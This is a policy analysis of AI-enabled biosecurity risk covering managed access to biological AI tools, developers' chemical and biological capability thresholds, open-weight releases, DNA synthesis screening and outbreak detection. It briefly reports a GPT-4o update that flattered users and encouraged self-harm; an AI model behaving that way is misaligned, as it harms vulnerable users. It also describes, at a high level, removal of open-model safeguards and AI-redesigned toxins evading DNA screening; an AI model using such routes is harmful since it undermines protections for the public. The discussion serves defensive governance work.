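The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, plans to build managed access into its Pandemic Preparedness Engine from the start. The engine will use AI agents to help develop vaccines, from tracking pathogens to applying for regulatory approval. Data providers, researchers, health officials and manufacturers around the world would use it, and users who wanted its riskier capabilities would go through stricter checks.

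In *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI’s Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, Carter and Olsen describe other planned safeguards, including an AI agent that would monitor the system for signs of misuse. CEPI is also working with RAND to identify ways someone might misuse the engine. But technical development has only just begun, so the access rules have not yet been used. Sarah Carter helped write both CEPI's plan and NTI's framework, and the philanthropy Sentinel Bio supported both, so the plan is not an independent endorsement of the framework.

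### One laboratory's application

Suppose a university laboratory is developing a vaccine against a virus that has caused a few small outbreaks. The laboratory's head wants a language model to help analyse results, but the public version keeps blocking her questions, so she applies to OpenAI's programme for biologists.

According to OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, a university researcher applying for access has to show who she is, where she works and that she may apply on the university's behalf. She also describes the research, which must fit the university's mission. OpenAI lists vaccine development as an acceptable purpose. It also asks about channels for reporting misconduct, controls on insiders (such as regular reviews of who has access) and a named person responsible for insider threats. A large university probably has most of these, while a small institute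 might have to create them.

If OpenAI approves the application, the laboratory can use the models only for the work it described, and its head must tell OpenAI if the research changes substantially. If she discovers that someone has been using a former student's account, the university has 24 hours to report it. OpenAI can demand more documents or suspend access at its sole discretion, and the programme's terms include no appeal process.

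Next, she wants to use a biological model that predicts how mutations affect the virus. The model's developer has rated it level 4. Under NTI's framework, she could use a hosted version after proving her identity and giving a scientific reason. To download it, she would need to show that a specific project requires the full model, perhaps because she wants to fine-tune it on the laboratory's own measurements.

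Those measurements might be BDL-3 data. If the data proposal became law, she would have to classify the measurements before starting the experiments, then train the model in a secure environment and probably leave the weights there. By this point, she would have proved her identity to a company, a tool developer and a data provider.

### Data and models that are already public

Bloomfield and colleagues accept that nobody can withdraw data that are already public, so their rules cover only new data. They argue that computing power and code are increasingly easy to get, while good biological data still take money and expertise to produce.

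This reply is strong for new measurements of how mutations change a virus, but weaker for ordinary viral sequences, many of which are already public. Maiwald and colleagues found that it took few resources to restore what filtering had removed from their protein models, and restricting future sequences from the same virus families would do little to increase the resources needed.

Withholding a model's weights has a similar limit, since it works only if the training data are private or training is expensive.

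### Scientists at poorer institutions

Evidence of legitimacy, such as publications, grants and a recognised institutional email address, is easier to get at a rich university. Carter and Butchello warn that measures of legitimacy are often biased against newer and poorer organisations, particularly in the Global South. Access can also be limited by country. At launch, GPT-Rosalind was available only to qualified enterprise customers in the United States, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*. Rosalind Biodefense accepts applications from anywhere, but OpenAI decides who qualifies.

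Proponents reply that hosts can accept other evidence, such as a reasonable explanation of the applicant's work, and have a person review it instead of relying on automated checks. They also recommend free or cheap hosted access. In March 2026, CEPI ran a workshop in Nairobi with the World Health Organization's Africa office, where participants wanted decisions about trusted users to account for local circumstances and to be overseen by representative bodies. CEPI says it will define clear, objective criteria in advance.

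Those aims partly conflict. Fixed criteria are easier to challenge but may exclude a good scientist with an unusual background. A reviewer with more freedom can admit that scientist, but can also quietly favour familiar institutions. Publishing approval rates and waiting times by country would help outsiders tell how reviewers use that freedom, but none of these programmes appears to publish them.

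Some scientists may also prefer not to identify themselves. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees said researchers might fear funding cuts or intimidation because of the subjects they study. Foreign scientists could find a platform run by the US government especially hard to trust.

### The burden of checks

If checking one applicant takes an hour, vetting 2,000 users would take one full-time employee about a year. OpenAI could manage that, but many academic groups could not, and they also lose staff when grants end. Vetting also burdens applicants. Bloomfield and colleagues note that committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data, and that scientists have found some decisions arbitrary.

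Academic incentives are another obstacle to restricting access. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a post by a University of Virginia academic who serves on promotion committees, says these committees have only recently begun to reward open-source software, and most would give little credit for a restricted release. Many journals also require authors to share their data and tools openly.

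Proponents want to move the work of managing access away from individual laboratories. NTI's framework recommends that funders pay for hosting and for shared platforms, which could check users consistently and give peer reviewers full access when they need it. Bloomfield and colleagues propose guaranteeing scientists a decision by a set date. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) suggests replacing US agencies' incompatible data agreements with a single tiered system, which could spare researchers repeated paperwork.

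These proposals would probably reduce the burden, but only if someone funds them, and the career problem would remain. The lighter checks at level 2 seem easiest to justify, since many scientists already register with an institutional email address to use databases of pathogen genomes.

### Users who pass the checks

Vetting is weakest against a trained scientist with real credentials and harmful plans. Some of the scientists Anthropic flagged in September 2026 might have passed a check of their publications and employers.

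Proponents answer that managed access includes controls after approval. A data provider can look for warning signs, such as a large download in the week before someone leaves a job, and a secure environment limits what users can take away. Vetted users also know that the host has their names and a record of their activity, which may deter some from misuse. These expectations are reasonable, but they depend on the host recognising a dangerous request or result, which is difficult in dual-use research.

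NTI's framework nevertheless lets some users download even level 4 tools, because other scientists need to reproduce and build on published work. This monitoring cannot cover downloaded tools. Carter and Butchello mention two alternatives: hosted services that let users fine-tune a model, and protected computers from which nobody can export the weights. For the few tools at level 4, these alternatives look safer than downloads because the host could still withdraw access from someone it had wrongly trusted. They would also meet many of the same scientific needs.

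## Deciding whether a model is safe enough to release

Before releasing a model, a developer has to decide who may use it and which safeguards it needs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind base that decision partly on capability thresholds they wrote themselves. A developer can correct a mistaken decision after release if it hosts the model itself, but not if it has published the weights.

### The companies' thresholds

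Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological (CB) weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's policy, gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of such a background. CB-2 concerns new weapons, which take much rarer expertise to develop.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, similarly defines two levels of biological and chemical risk. A model is High if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known biological or chemical threats than the tools available in 2021. It is Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could make a biological threat without human help once connected to laboratory equipment.

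The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had only one capability level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reached that level if it helped people with low to medium resources enough to increase the expected harm on a severe scale.

| Company | Help with known threats | Help with new threats | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1 | CB-2 | Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) and Haiku 5.5 (October 2026): treated as CB-1, below CB-2 |
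| OpenAI | High | Critical | Leading models treated as High since July 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Uplift level 1 | No separate level | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025): below the level |

The companies usually say they "treat" a model as having reached a threshold, because they are not sure that it has. Anthropic says it is hard to say with full confidence whether any model passes CB-1. OpenAI lacked definitive evidence when it first treated a system, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology. Waiting for proof would mean waiting for uplift trials, and the largest one so far was too small to detect a moderate effect. The precaution is reasonable because wrongly assuming that a model is safe could be much worse than inconveniencing biologists by wrongly assuming that it is dangerous.

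Google DeepMind asks whether a model increases expected harm, which depends on how many people would try to misuse it and how far they would get. Anthropic and OpenAI ask whether the model gives significant help. Two companies could therefore classify equally capable models differently, so the table doesn't show that Gemini 3 Pro knew less virology than its rivals. Google DeepMind has released newer models since Gemini 3 Pro.

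A threshold also doesn't determine who gets access. OpenAI says it released GPT-5.5 widely after tests that included attempts by specialists to misuse its biology capabilities. It then trained the model further for life sciences research and offered the result only to trusted organisations with strong security, according to its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026).

### When a company rewrites its threshold

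In May 2026 Anthropic changed its definition of CB-2. The old definition concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* from ConductAtlas, which records changes to companies' policies. To reach CB-2 under the new definition, a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon.

Anthropic called this a clarification. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach and therefore weakens the policy. He also objects to the assumption that a shortage of top specialists is the only obstacle that matters. He seems right that the threshold is harder to reach, since a model can help a team of experts a great deal without being able to replace any of them.

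When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, it judged that the underlying model had not reached CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic also thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Under the old definition, this help might have put the model over the threshold if it extended to new weapons.

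One defence of the new wording is that a threshold based on "significant help" is hard to apply consistently, because almost any good research assistant helps a team of experts somewhat. Whether a model can replace a specialist is a clearer question. But if the company thought the old threshold was unworkable, it could have kept an intermediate level for models that greatly help experts without replacing them.

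Anthropic had already reduced the role of yes-or-no thresholds in February 2026. According to *Section 2*, a summary of its evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, the company now gives more weight to an overall assessment of risk, which it publishes in regular Risk Reports. When a new model is significantly more capable, Anthropic has to explain how the model changes the previous assessment. An overall assessment lets the company consider evidence that a threshold would leave out, but it also makes a broken promise harder to prove, because there is no fixed point at which the company must act.

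### Claude Opus 5.5, from tests to release

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and described it as its most capable general release so far. Anthropic (2026) summarises the release decision in its Transparency Hub, which condenses the system card. The company tested the model without the classifiers that protect the public version.

Anthropic found Opus 5.5 broadly as capable on known weapons as earlier models it had treated as CB-1. It therefore put Opus 5.5 in the same category, without trying to prove that the model would help a novice succeed.

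The decision on new weapons was harder. Opus 5.5 performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5.1, which had made modest gains over earlier models in automated tests. Anthropic then relied on experts who probed the model for dangerous capabilities. They found that it struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented papers because it had relied on their abstracts, and made scientific errors that users outside the relevant specialty didn't notice. Anthropic concluded that the model couldn't replace scarce human expertise and was therefore below CB-2.

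The new definition makes this conclusion easier to reach. If a model has to replace a specialist, its errors are a serious flaw because nobody else on the team would catch them. A team that already has the right specialist would catch many of these errors and could still benefit from the rest of the model's work. The experts' findings are therefore stronger evidence that Opus 5.5 can't replace specialists than that it wouldn't help them.

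It is also unclear how close the model came to CB-2. For a different risk, the automation of AI research, Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 scored 55.8% on an internal engineering test and that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. The company gives no comparable figures for new biological weapons. A single number could mislead, but even a rough one would help outsiders judge whether the next model is likely to reach CB-2.

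Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which include classifiers. It also applied the broader biology restrictions it had introduced for Fable 5, which limit help with dual-use research. Claude Sonnet 5.5, released the same month, is also in the CB-1 category but doesn't have those broader restrictions. Anthropic estimates that Sonnet 5.5 is well below Opus 5.5 in the abilities needed to develop new weapons.

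In practice, Anthropic already has an intermediate level between CB-1 and CB-2. This is sensible because the company can restrict a worrying model before it reaches the higher threshold. But the intermediate level has no name or published boundary, so outsiders can't predict which models will get the broader restrictions.

Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October, shows why Anthropic can't rely on one score. It beat Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on part of a test that involved predicting the properties of RNA sequences, but it struggled to use its predictions to design new sequences and did poorly on long research tasks. Anthropic ran only automated tests on it, without human experts or participants, because it was less capable overall than the company's leading models.

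Anthropic's summary of Opus 5.5 mentions outside testing by METR, but only on the automation of AI research. It mentions no outside test of the model's biology capabilities.

Some risk remains after all these steps. For Mythos 5.1, whose abilities with new weapons are similar, Anthropic described the remaining risk of a chemical or biological catastrophe as "low but not negligible". Despite its safeguards, Claude had given some help to the scientists whose blocked accounts CBS News reported on in September. According to NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning*, the company warned in its filing to sell shares to the public that its protections against weapons development could be bypassed or "fail to operate as intended". Companies have legal reasons to list every serious risk in such a filing, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely a failure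 is.

| Step | What Anthropic reports | What an outsider can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Results similar to Mythos 5.1 on new weapons | Partly: others can run some of the tests, but only Anthropic can supply the version without safeguards |
| CB-1 | Treated as reached | Little needs checking, because Anthropic assumes the more dangerous answer |
| CB-2 | Not reached, mainly because of experts' findings | Almost nothing without the experts' records |
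| Safeguards | Classifiers and broader biology restrictions | Partly: users can see which requests the service blocks, but not how it would handle every determined attacker |
| Outside checks | METR's testing of AI research | No outside biology result to examine |
| Remaining risk | "Low but not negligible" for Mythos 5.1 | Only whether the reasoning is consistent |

Without access to the experts' records or the unprotected model, outsiders mostly have to review documents. For example, *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, compares how transparent and verifiable that card is with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Such reviews can reveal missing information, but can't show whether a model is dangerous.

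The CB-2 decision most needs an outside check, because it depends heavily on judgement and Anthropic benefits commercially if the answer is no. Anthropic could give a trusted institute the unprotected model and the experts' records and let it publish its conclusion, without anything hazardous being made public. SecureBio tested an unprotected version of GPT-5.6 Sol before release, so this kind of access is practical.

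### A release that nobody can reverse

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and people outside the company found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. If someone discovered a dangerous capability in it, OpenAI could remove its own copy but not the copies people had already downloaded.

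OpenAI took more care than most developers before releasing gpt-oss. In July 2025 it delayed the release for extra safety tests, which included fine-tuning the model to perform malicious tasks. This was a good test because the fine-tuned model was closer to what an attacker could create than the finished model was. According to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, the company concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than others already available, and released it. Hundreds of versions without the original safeguards later appeared online.

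Özcan and colleagues object that comparing a model with those already available means the baseline changes with every release. Suppose each of ten open releases helps an attacker 10% more than the one before. None of them looks much more dangerous than its predecessor, but the tenth helps about 2.6 times as much as the model available before the first (1.1¹⁰). Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's 2021 baseline, would reveal the accumulated change. Comparing a model with existing ones still helps estimate what one more release adds, so a developer should report both comparisons.

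Few developers test their open models as thoroughly. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, RAND, May 2026) proposed four criteria that evaluations of open-weight models should meet, and reviewed 37 families of models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four criteria, and most met none. The review assessed how developers test their models, so the other 36 families aren't necessarily dangerous, but it does show that developers were making irreversible decisions without the evidence that the researchers think those decisions need.

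RAND has also tested some open-weight models. In an October 2026 interview with RAND, Steph Guerra said her team found that these models were about as capable as leading models and that their safeguards were easy and cheap to remove. She added that information is only one small step towards an attack.

Running or fine-tuning the largest open models takes expensive computers and technical skill, which makes them harder to misuse in that respect. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that this concentrates the risk among people with substantial resources. But a novice who downloads a version someone else has modified needs only enough money to rent a computer that can run it.

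### How long hosted safeguards buy

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Earlier estimates were longer. According to CFG, Epoch AI put the gap at 5 to 22 months in 2024, depending on the task. Casper and colleagues later cited 6 to 12 months.

If the four-month estimate applied to biology, keeping a dangerous capability behind classifiers and identity checks would delay its spread by about four months. That may be long enough to warn governments or fix a specific weakness, but it is too short to build a vaccine factory or pass a law on DNA screening.

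However, general capability may be a poor guide to capability in biology. A developer could release an open model that matches closed models from a few months earlier at coding but lacks hazardous virology knowledge because its training data was filtered. Open models would then trail closed ones in dangerous biology by more than four months. Current tests don't show this. The best open-weight model in Reflection AI's comparison scored about as high on practical virology as GPT-5.6 Sol did on a fuller version of the test. The gap depends partly on what developers of open models choose to remove, but a few careful developers can't lengthen it alone, because people will use the most capable model that anyone has released.

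### The case for openness

Much of what is publicly known about biosecurity safeguards comes from open models. Researchers with only chat access to a model can't study whether filtered knowledge returns after fine-tuning, or examine the model's internals for traces of that knowledge. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese open-weight model, allowed independent safety research on a model close to the most capable of its time. Outsiders can also check a developer's claims about an open model without asking permission.

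Biologists have practical reasons to want open models too. A hospital can analyse patient records without sending them to an outside company, and a laboratory with unreliable internet can keep working. Tse and colleagues add that people can adapt open models to languages and specialised tasks that large companies neglect. A virologist whose questions keep triggering a hosted model's classifier can use an open model instead, with no risk that a company will change its rules mid-project.

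There is also a political argument for open weights. If only a few companies control the most capable models, they and their governments decide who may do advanced research. Vetting users gives them even more influence, and scientists in poorer countries are among those most likely to be refused. With open weights, these scientists can download a model and nobody can later revoke their access to it.

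The value of these benefits is harder to estimate. CFG cites a study estimating that open-source software will eventually add about 2.2% to national economies, but ordinary software is a weak guide to AI models. The number of open generative AI projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, nearly doubled in 2024, to about 150,000. This growth indicates strong demand, but not how much of the work would have been impossible with closed models.

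Defenders of openness also argue that the only relevant risk is the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as Tse and colleagues describe it, accepts that the benefits of releasing a model's weights may outweigh the added risk. They almost certainly do for the great majority of models. A small language model, or one well behind its open competitors, gives an attacker almost nothing new.

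The dispute is therefore mainly about the few open models that would be first to offer a dangerous capability. The argument about added risk counts against releasing those models, because no equivalent is available. The benefits of release also depend less on the dangerous capability than supporters sometimes suggest. A hospital doesn't need a model that can troubleshoot work on pandemic viruses to summarise its records. Filtering out that knowledge before release would keep most of the benefits of openness, although fine-tuning could restore some of the knowledge.

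### Proposed rules for open releases

CFG proposes that developers release a model in stages rather than simply choose between open and closed, with stricter conditions for more capable models. Developers would make the weights public only when there is credible evidence that the risks are manageable. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, who wrote the proposal, later suggested giving some weights only to verified users for approved purposes. According to Casper and colleagues, staged release also lets a developer watch how people use a hosted version first and change its plans before the decision becomes permanent.

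The framework by Tse and colleagues comes from Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models. It uses red lines for unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines as early warnings. To judge how close a model is to a line, a developer considers four things:

- where and how people will use the model
- who might misuse it
- what the model enables them to do
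- how well society could withstand the result

Rules for open models differ from those for closed models mainly in the margin of safety. Tse and colleagues want lower warning thresholds for open models because safeguards on a company's servers don't protect a downloaded model. A capability that a company could safely offer with classifiers might then be enough to rule out publishing the weights.

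This is the right principle, but the framework is voluntary and states that it doesn't settle every conflict between openness and safety. Z.AI also has a commercial interest in continuing to release open models. Since GLM-5.2 did so well on practical virology, publishing a full assessment of Z.AI's next model under the framework would be a good test of whether the rules ever delay a release.

Licences offer little extra protection. CFG points to allegations that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, even though the licence forbade it. A licence may deter a company that fears a lawsuit, but it is unlikely to deter someone who is already willing to commit a crime as serious as a biological attack.

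### What the law requires

The European Union has the most demanding rules. Since August 2025 its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. Open-weight models are exempt from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk.

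A voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers can comply with the Act. Its safety chapter lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks among those that developers must always assess. CFG notes that, because open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, the code emphasises safeguards before release and clear warnings to people who build on the models. Meta refused to sign the code but must still comply with the Act.

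Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power is still new, and no fine over biological risk appears to be public yet.

The United States has no equivalent federal law, but California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines to include expert-level help with a biological weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

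California's law lets companies set their own thresholds. If Anthropic ignored its own policy after a model reached CB-2, the state could take it to court. But a company may rewrite its policy, as Anthropic did with CB-2, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The limit on computing power also leaves gaps. Reflection AI's Beam was among the best open-weight models on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, but it is probably below California's limit. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of calculations used in training by multiplying a model's parameters by its training tokens and then by six. Beam has 501 billion parameters and learned from 23.8 trillion tokens, so the rule gives at most about 7 × 10²⁵ calculations for its main round of training.

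New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Neither state sets a level of biological capability at which a developer must keep a model from the public. California does not appear to have penalised any company over biological risk so far.

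## Checks outside the model, from DNA orders to early detection

Anyone with an open-weight model can remove its refusals, and determined users sometimes get past the safeguards on hosted models. Guerra told RAND that planners should always assume people will find ways around any single measure. Researchers therefore want at least one barrier that doesn't depend on an AI model. The most obvious place for it is the point where a digital design becomes a physical molecule.

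A laboratory that needs a gene usually sends the sequence to a DNA manufacturer, which ships the DNA within days. The manufacturer can refuse the order whether the sequence came from a chatbot, a biological AI model or a textbook.

### How manufacturers screen an order

Software compares each DNA order with a database of "sequences of concern", mostly from known pathogens and toxins. According to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, the software compares both the DNA and the protein it encodes, and flags close matches for further review.

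The manufacturer also verifies the customer's identity and checks whether the institution is legitimate and the stated purpose plausible. An order for a viral gene might be routine from a vaccine laboratory but worrying from someone with no link to research. When the software and the customer's details don't settle the matter, a member of staff decides. *Beyond sequence similarity* describes the customer check as an independent safeguard that can't replace the sequence check. For example, a malicious employee of a respected laboratory could pass the customer check but fail the sequence check.

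James Diggans, who heads biosecurity at the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, said that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. Because hazardous orders are so rare, nearly every flagged order comes from a legitimate scientist, whose research the review delays. Classifiers on chatbots also mostly flag legitimate users.

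Screening software works well on clear cases. NIST sent developers a set of sequences without revealing which ones it considered dangerous. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* reports that every tool caught more than 95% of the sequences of concern and classified more than 97% of all sequences correctly.

Borderline cases are harder because experts have lacked an agreed definition of a sequence of concern. A dangerous virus shares many ordinary genes with harmless relatives, and flagging all of them would mainly burden researchers. *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern* tested four screening systems on 1.1 million sequences from controlled pathogens and toxins, their uncontrolled relatives and harmless sources. All four agreed on more than 80% of the sequences. The study team then worked with outside experts on common rules for viruses that could cause human pandemics,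 controlled toxins and some low-risk genes.

### Who maintains the lists and the software

The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) is an industry group whose members screen their DNA orders. Government lists of dangerous organisms and toxins don't specify which DNA sequences to look for, so the IGSC maintains a shared sequence database. In 2025 it set up a separate body, the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, to develop a list with a wider group of experts, according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*.

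IBBIS, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, develops free screening software and works on international standards. SecureDNA, a nonprofit, also offers free screening, and encrypts orders so that a manufacturer can check them without revealing a customer's unpublished research. Free software lowers the cost of screening, but a manufacturer still has to pay staff to review the orders it flags.

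### A flaw that researchers found and repaired

Screening by similarity works only if a dangerous sequence resembles one in the database. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, began to worry that AI protein design tools could alter known toxins enough to escape this screening. He and his colleague Bruce Wittmann designed new versions of one toxin on a computer and asked DNA manufacturers to test their screening on them. The Tech (2025) reports that virtually all the redesigned sequences passed the screening.

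Horvitz and Wittmann took their findings to a workshop that October, where the White House National Security Council's biosecurity lead advised them not to distribute the paper. They then adopted a practice from cybersecurity, where researchers privately tell software makers about a flaw and give them time to fix it before publishing. Manufacturers, screening developers and IBBIS joined the work, and the developers updated their software. The study appeared in *Science* in October 2025, about two years after the first test.

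Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested four screening systems on about 76,000 redesigned versions of 72 harmful proteins. The systems caught nearly all the proteins in their original form but missed many of the redesigned ones. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an earlier version of their paper, reports that the updated systems caught an average of 97% of the redesigned sequences most likely to work like the originals.

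| Stage | What the researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 pilot | Redesigned versions of one toxin | Virtually none caught |
| Larger study, before the updates | Redesigned versions of 72 proteins | Many missed, with large differences between systems |
| Larger study, after the updates | The versions judged most likely to work | 97% caught on average |

Screening did improve, but the pilot's near-zero detection rate and the final 97% aren't directly comparable, because the pilot covered only one toxin and the final figure leaves out designs that probably wouldn't work. The 97% is also an average across four systems, so one could be much weaker than the others. If three caught 99% and the fourth caught 91%, the average would still be 97%.

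The researchers made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the designs would have been harmful. They used software to predict which ones were likely to work, and the predictions could be wrong. This was a sensible compromise, since making the proteins would have been dangerous, but it leaves the practical importance of the original flaw uncertain.

Most of the study's 12 authors work for organisations that make DNA or screening software. Because of their involvement, the repair reached manufacturers before the paper came out, but the companies also helped to assess their own products. In a later, harder test, described in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, two of the four updated tools performed well without further changes, and the other two improved after upgrades. That study has some of the same authors, so an independent test would still be useful.

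Developers will need to keep updating the software as design tools improve. The longer-term aim is to predict what a sequence does, regardless of which sequences it resembles. That would also reduce false alarms from harmless genes that come from dangerous organisms. But predicting function is much harder than comparing sequences, and the knowledge needed to recognise a harmful protein reliably could also help someone design one.

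### What US law would require

Many leading American manufacturers already screen orders, largely under voluntary guidelines. On 29 January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make screening compulsory, which they announced on 4 February. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would give the Department of Commerce a year to write regulations covering anyone who sells synthetic DNA or RNA, or machines that make them, to people in the United States.

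These companies would have to screen sequences against an official list and verify their customers. Auditors would check their records and randomly test the companies with simulated suspicious orders. A system that protects customers' privacy would let officials or an independent body look for worrying patterns across companies. To limit the burden on researchers, companies could offer universities with good records a faster review and skip customer checks for clearly harmless products.

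A company that broke the rules could owe up to $750,000 in damages, and an individual up to $500,000. Losing customers may be a stronger incentive for a large manufacturer, because recipients of federal money, including most American university laboratories, could buy only from companies that comply.

An official list could still fall behind the technology. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* argues that fixed lists won't be enough once people can easily design new organisms, which it considers well beyond current AI. The bill partly addresses this with a fast procedure for adding sequences, a review of the rules at least every two years and research into predicting what sequences do.

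The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) supports the bill and notes that many leading companies already meet similar standards. The law would therefore mainly affect companies that don't screen orders, which can charge less than those that do because they avoid the cost. It wouldn't apply to foreign companies with no American customers, so other countries would need their own rules.

As of late April 2026, Congress had taken no action on the bill beyond its introduction, according to AIP's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

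### RAND's nine measures and the people they might stop

DNA screening does little to stop a government that can make its own DNA. In August 2026 RAND published a strategy of nine measures, including screening, that serve four aims. Guerra's team considered what different kinds of attacker could do at each step, from the first idea to a finished weapon, and where each measure would hinder them.

| Aim | Examples | Who it would mainly stop or discourage |
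|---|---|---|
| Limit access to dangerous information | Model safeguards, managed access to tools and data | Individuals with few resources |
| Limit access to materials | Synthesis screening | Individuals with few resources |
| Detect misuse before an attack | Monitoring, sharing of warnings | Determined people who get past the access controls |
| Make an attack less worthwhile | Rapid response, identifying the attacker | States and well-funded groups |

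The last aim depends on deterrence, which means persuading someone that an attack would fail or bring punishment. Deterrence works better on a government, which has a country to protect, than on a lone extremist who expects to die. Access controls work better against the extremist than the government, so the two approaches complement each other fairly well. Both may fail against a trained scientist acting alone, who may already have the knowledge and materials and may not fear punishment, so detection before an attack matters most in that case.

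RAND used expert judgement to match measures to attackers. No one has measured how often each one would stop each kind of attacker, and attacks are too rare to work out the rates from past cases.

Detecting misuse often requires several organisations to share what they know. An AI company might notice an odd conversation and a DNA manufacturer might notice an odd order, without either having enough evidence to act. Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* explains that RAND wants a central system for combining these signals, which no company could build alone.

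To see why combining them helps, suppose one customer in a million is planning an attack, and three companies each notice a warning sign that is ten times as common among attackers as among honest scientists. One sign raises the chance that a customer is an attacker to about one in 100,000. Three unrelated signs raise it 1,000-fold (10 × 10 × 10), to about one in 1,000. That could justify a closer look, but about 999 of every 1,000 people with all three signs would still be innocent. A central system would therefore need strict limits on who can see the data and what they can do with it. RAND acknowledges that the strategy will require clearer laws and changes to institutions.

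*Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) also recommends linking the digital and physical checks. One of its priorities is to examine a design's audit log, a record of how someone produced it, before making the DNA. A manufacturer could then see whether the design came from a service with safeguards. Designs made with downloaded tools might have no log, but many honest scientists use those tools, so a missing log would be weak grounds for suspicion.

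### Detecting an outbreak early

If every earlier barrier fails, the outbreak has to be detected quickly and the harm limited. Public health agencies can look for unusual illnesses in hospitals, and laboratories can search genetic data from patients or wastewater for unfamiliar pathogens. SecureBio's detection programme does this kind of work, which is also among the first tasks of the new UK AI Biosecurity Lab.

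Detecting outbreaks quickly matters because infections can grow exponentially. If infections double every four days, finding an outbreak 12 days sooner means finding it three doublings earlier, at one-eighth the size. Because early detection helps against outbreaks of any origin, it is easier to justify than a measure that helps only if someone misuses AI.

Early detection may also deter attacks. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) notes that RAND treats public health preparedness as a form of deterrence, because an attacker has less to gain from an outbreak that doctors can contain. A workshop summary from CGSR (2026), a security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, adds that people expect any biological attack to be covert. Deterrence would then depend on quickly showing that an attack had happened and who was responsible. The summary concludes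 that most of the necessary technologies now exist, but the United States has not combined them into one system.

In July 2026 the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* called for investment in AI for disease surveillance, diagnosis and the development of treatments. But AI analysis can't make up for missing samples, so a country that tests few patients would gain much less from it than one that tests many. Identifying an attacker is harder still, because genetic data may suggest where a pathogen came from without showing who released it.

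### How much experts think safeguards would help

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to quantify the combined effect of safeguards. For its 2025 survey, it recruited 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 people with strong records in general forecasting. It asked them for the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, then asked how their answers would change under various assumptions.

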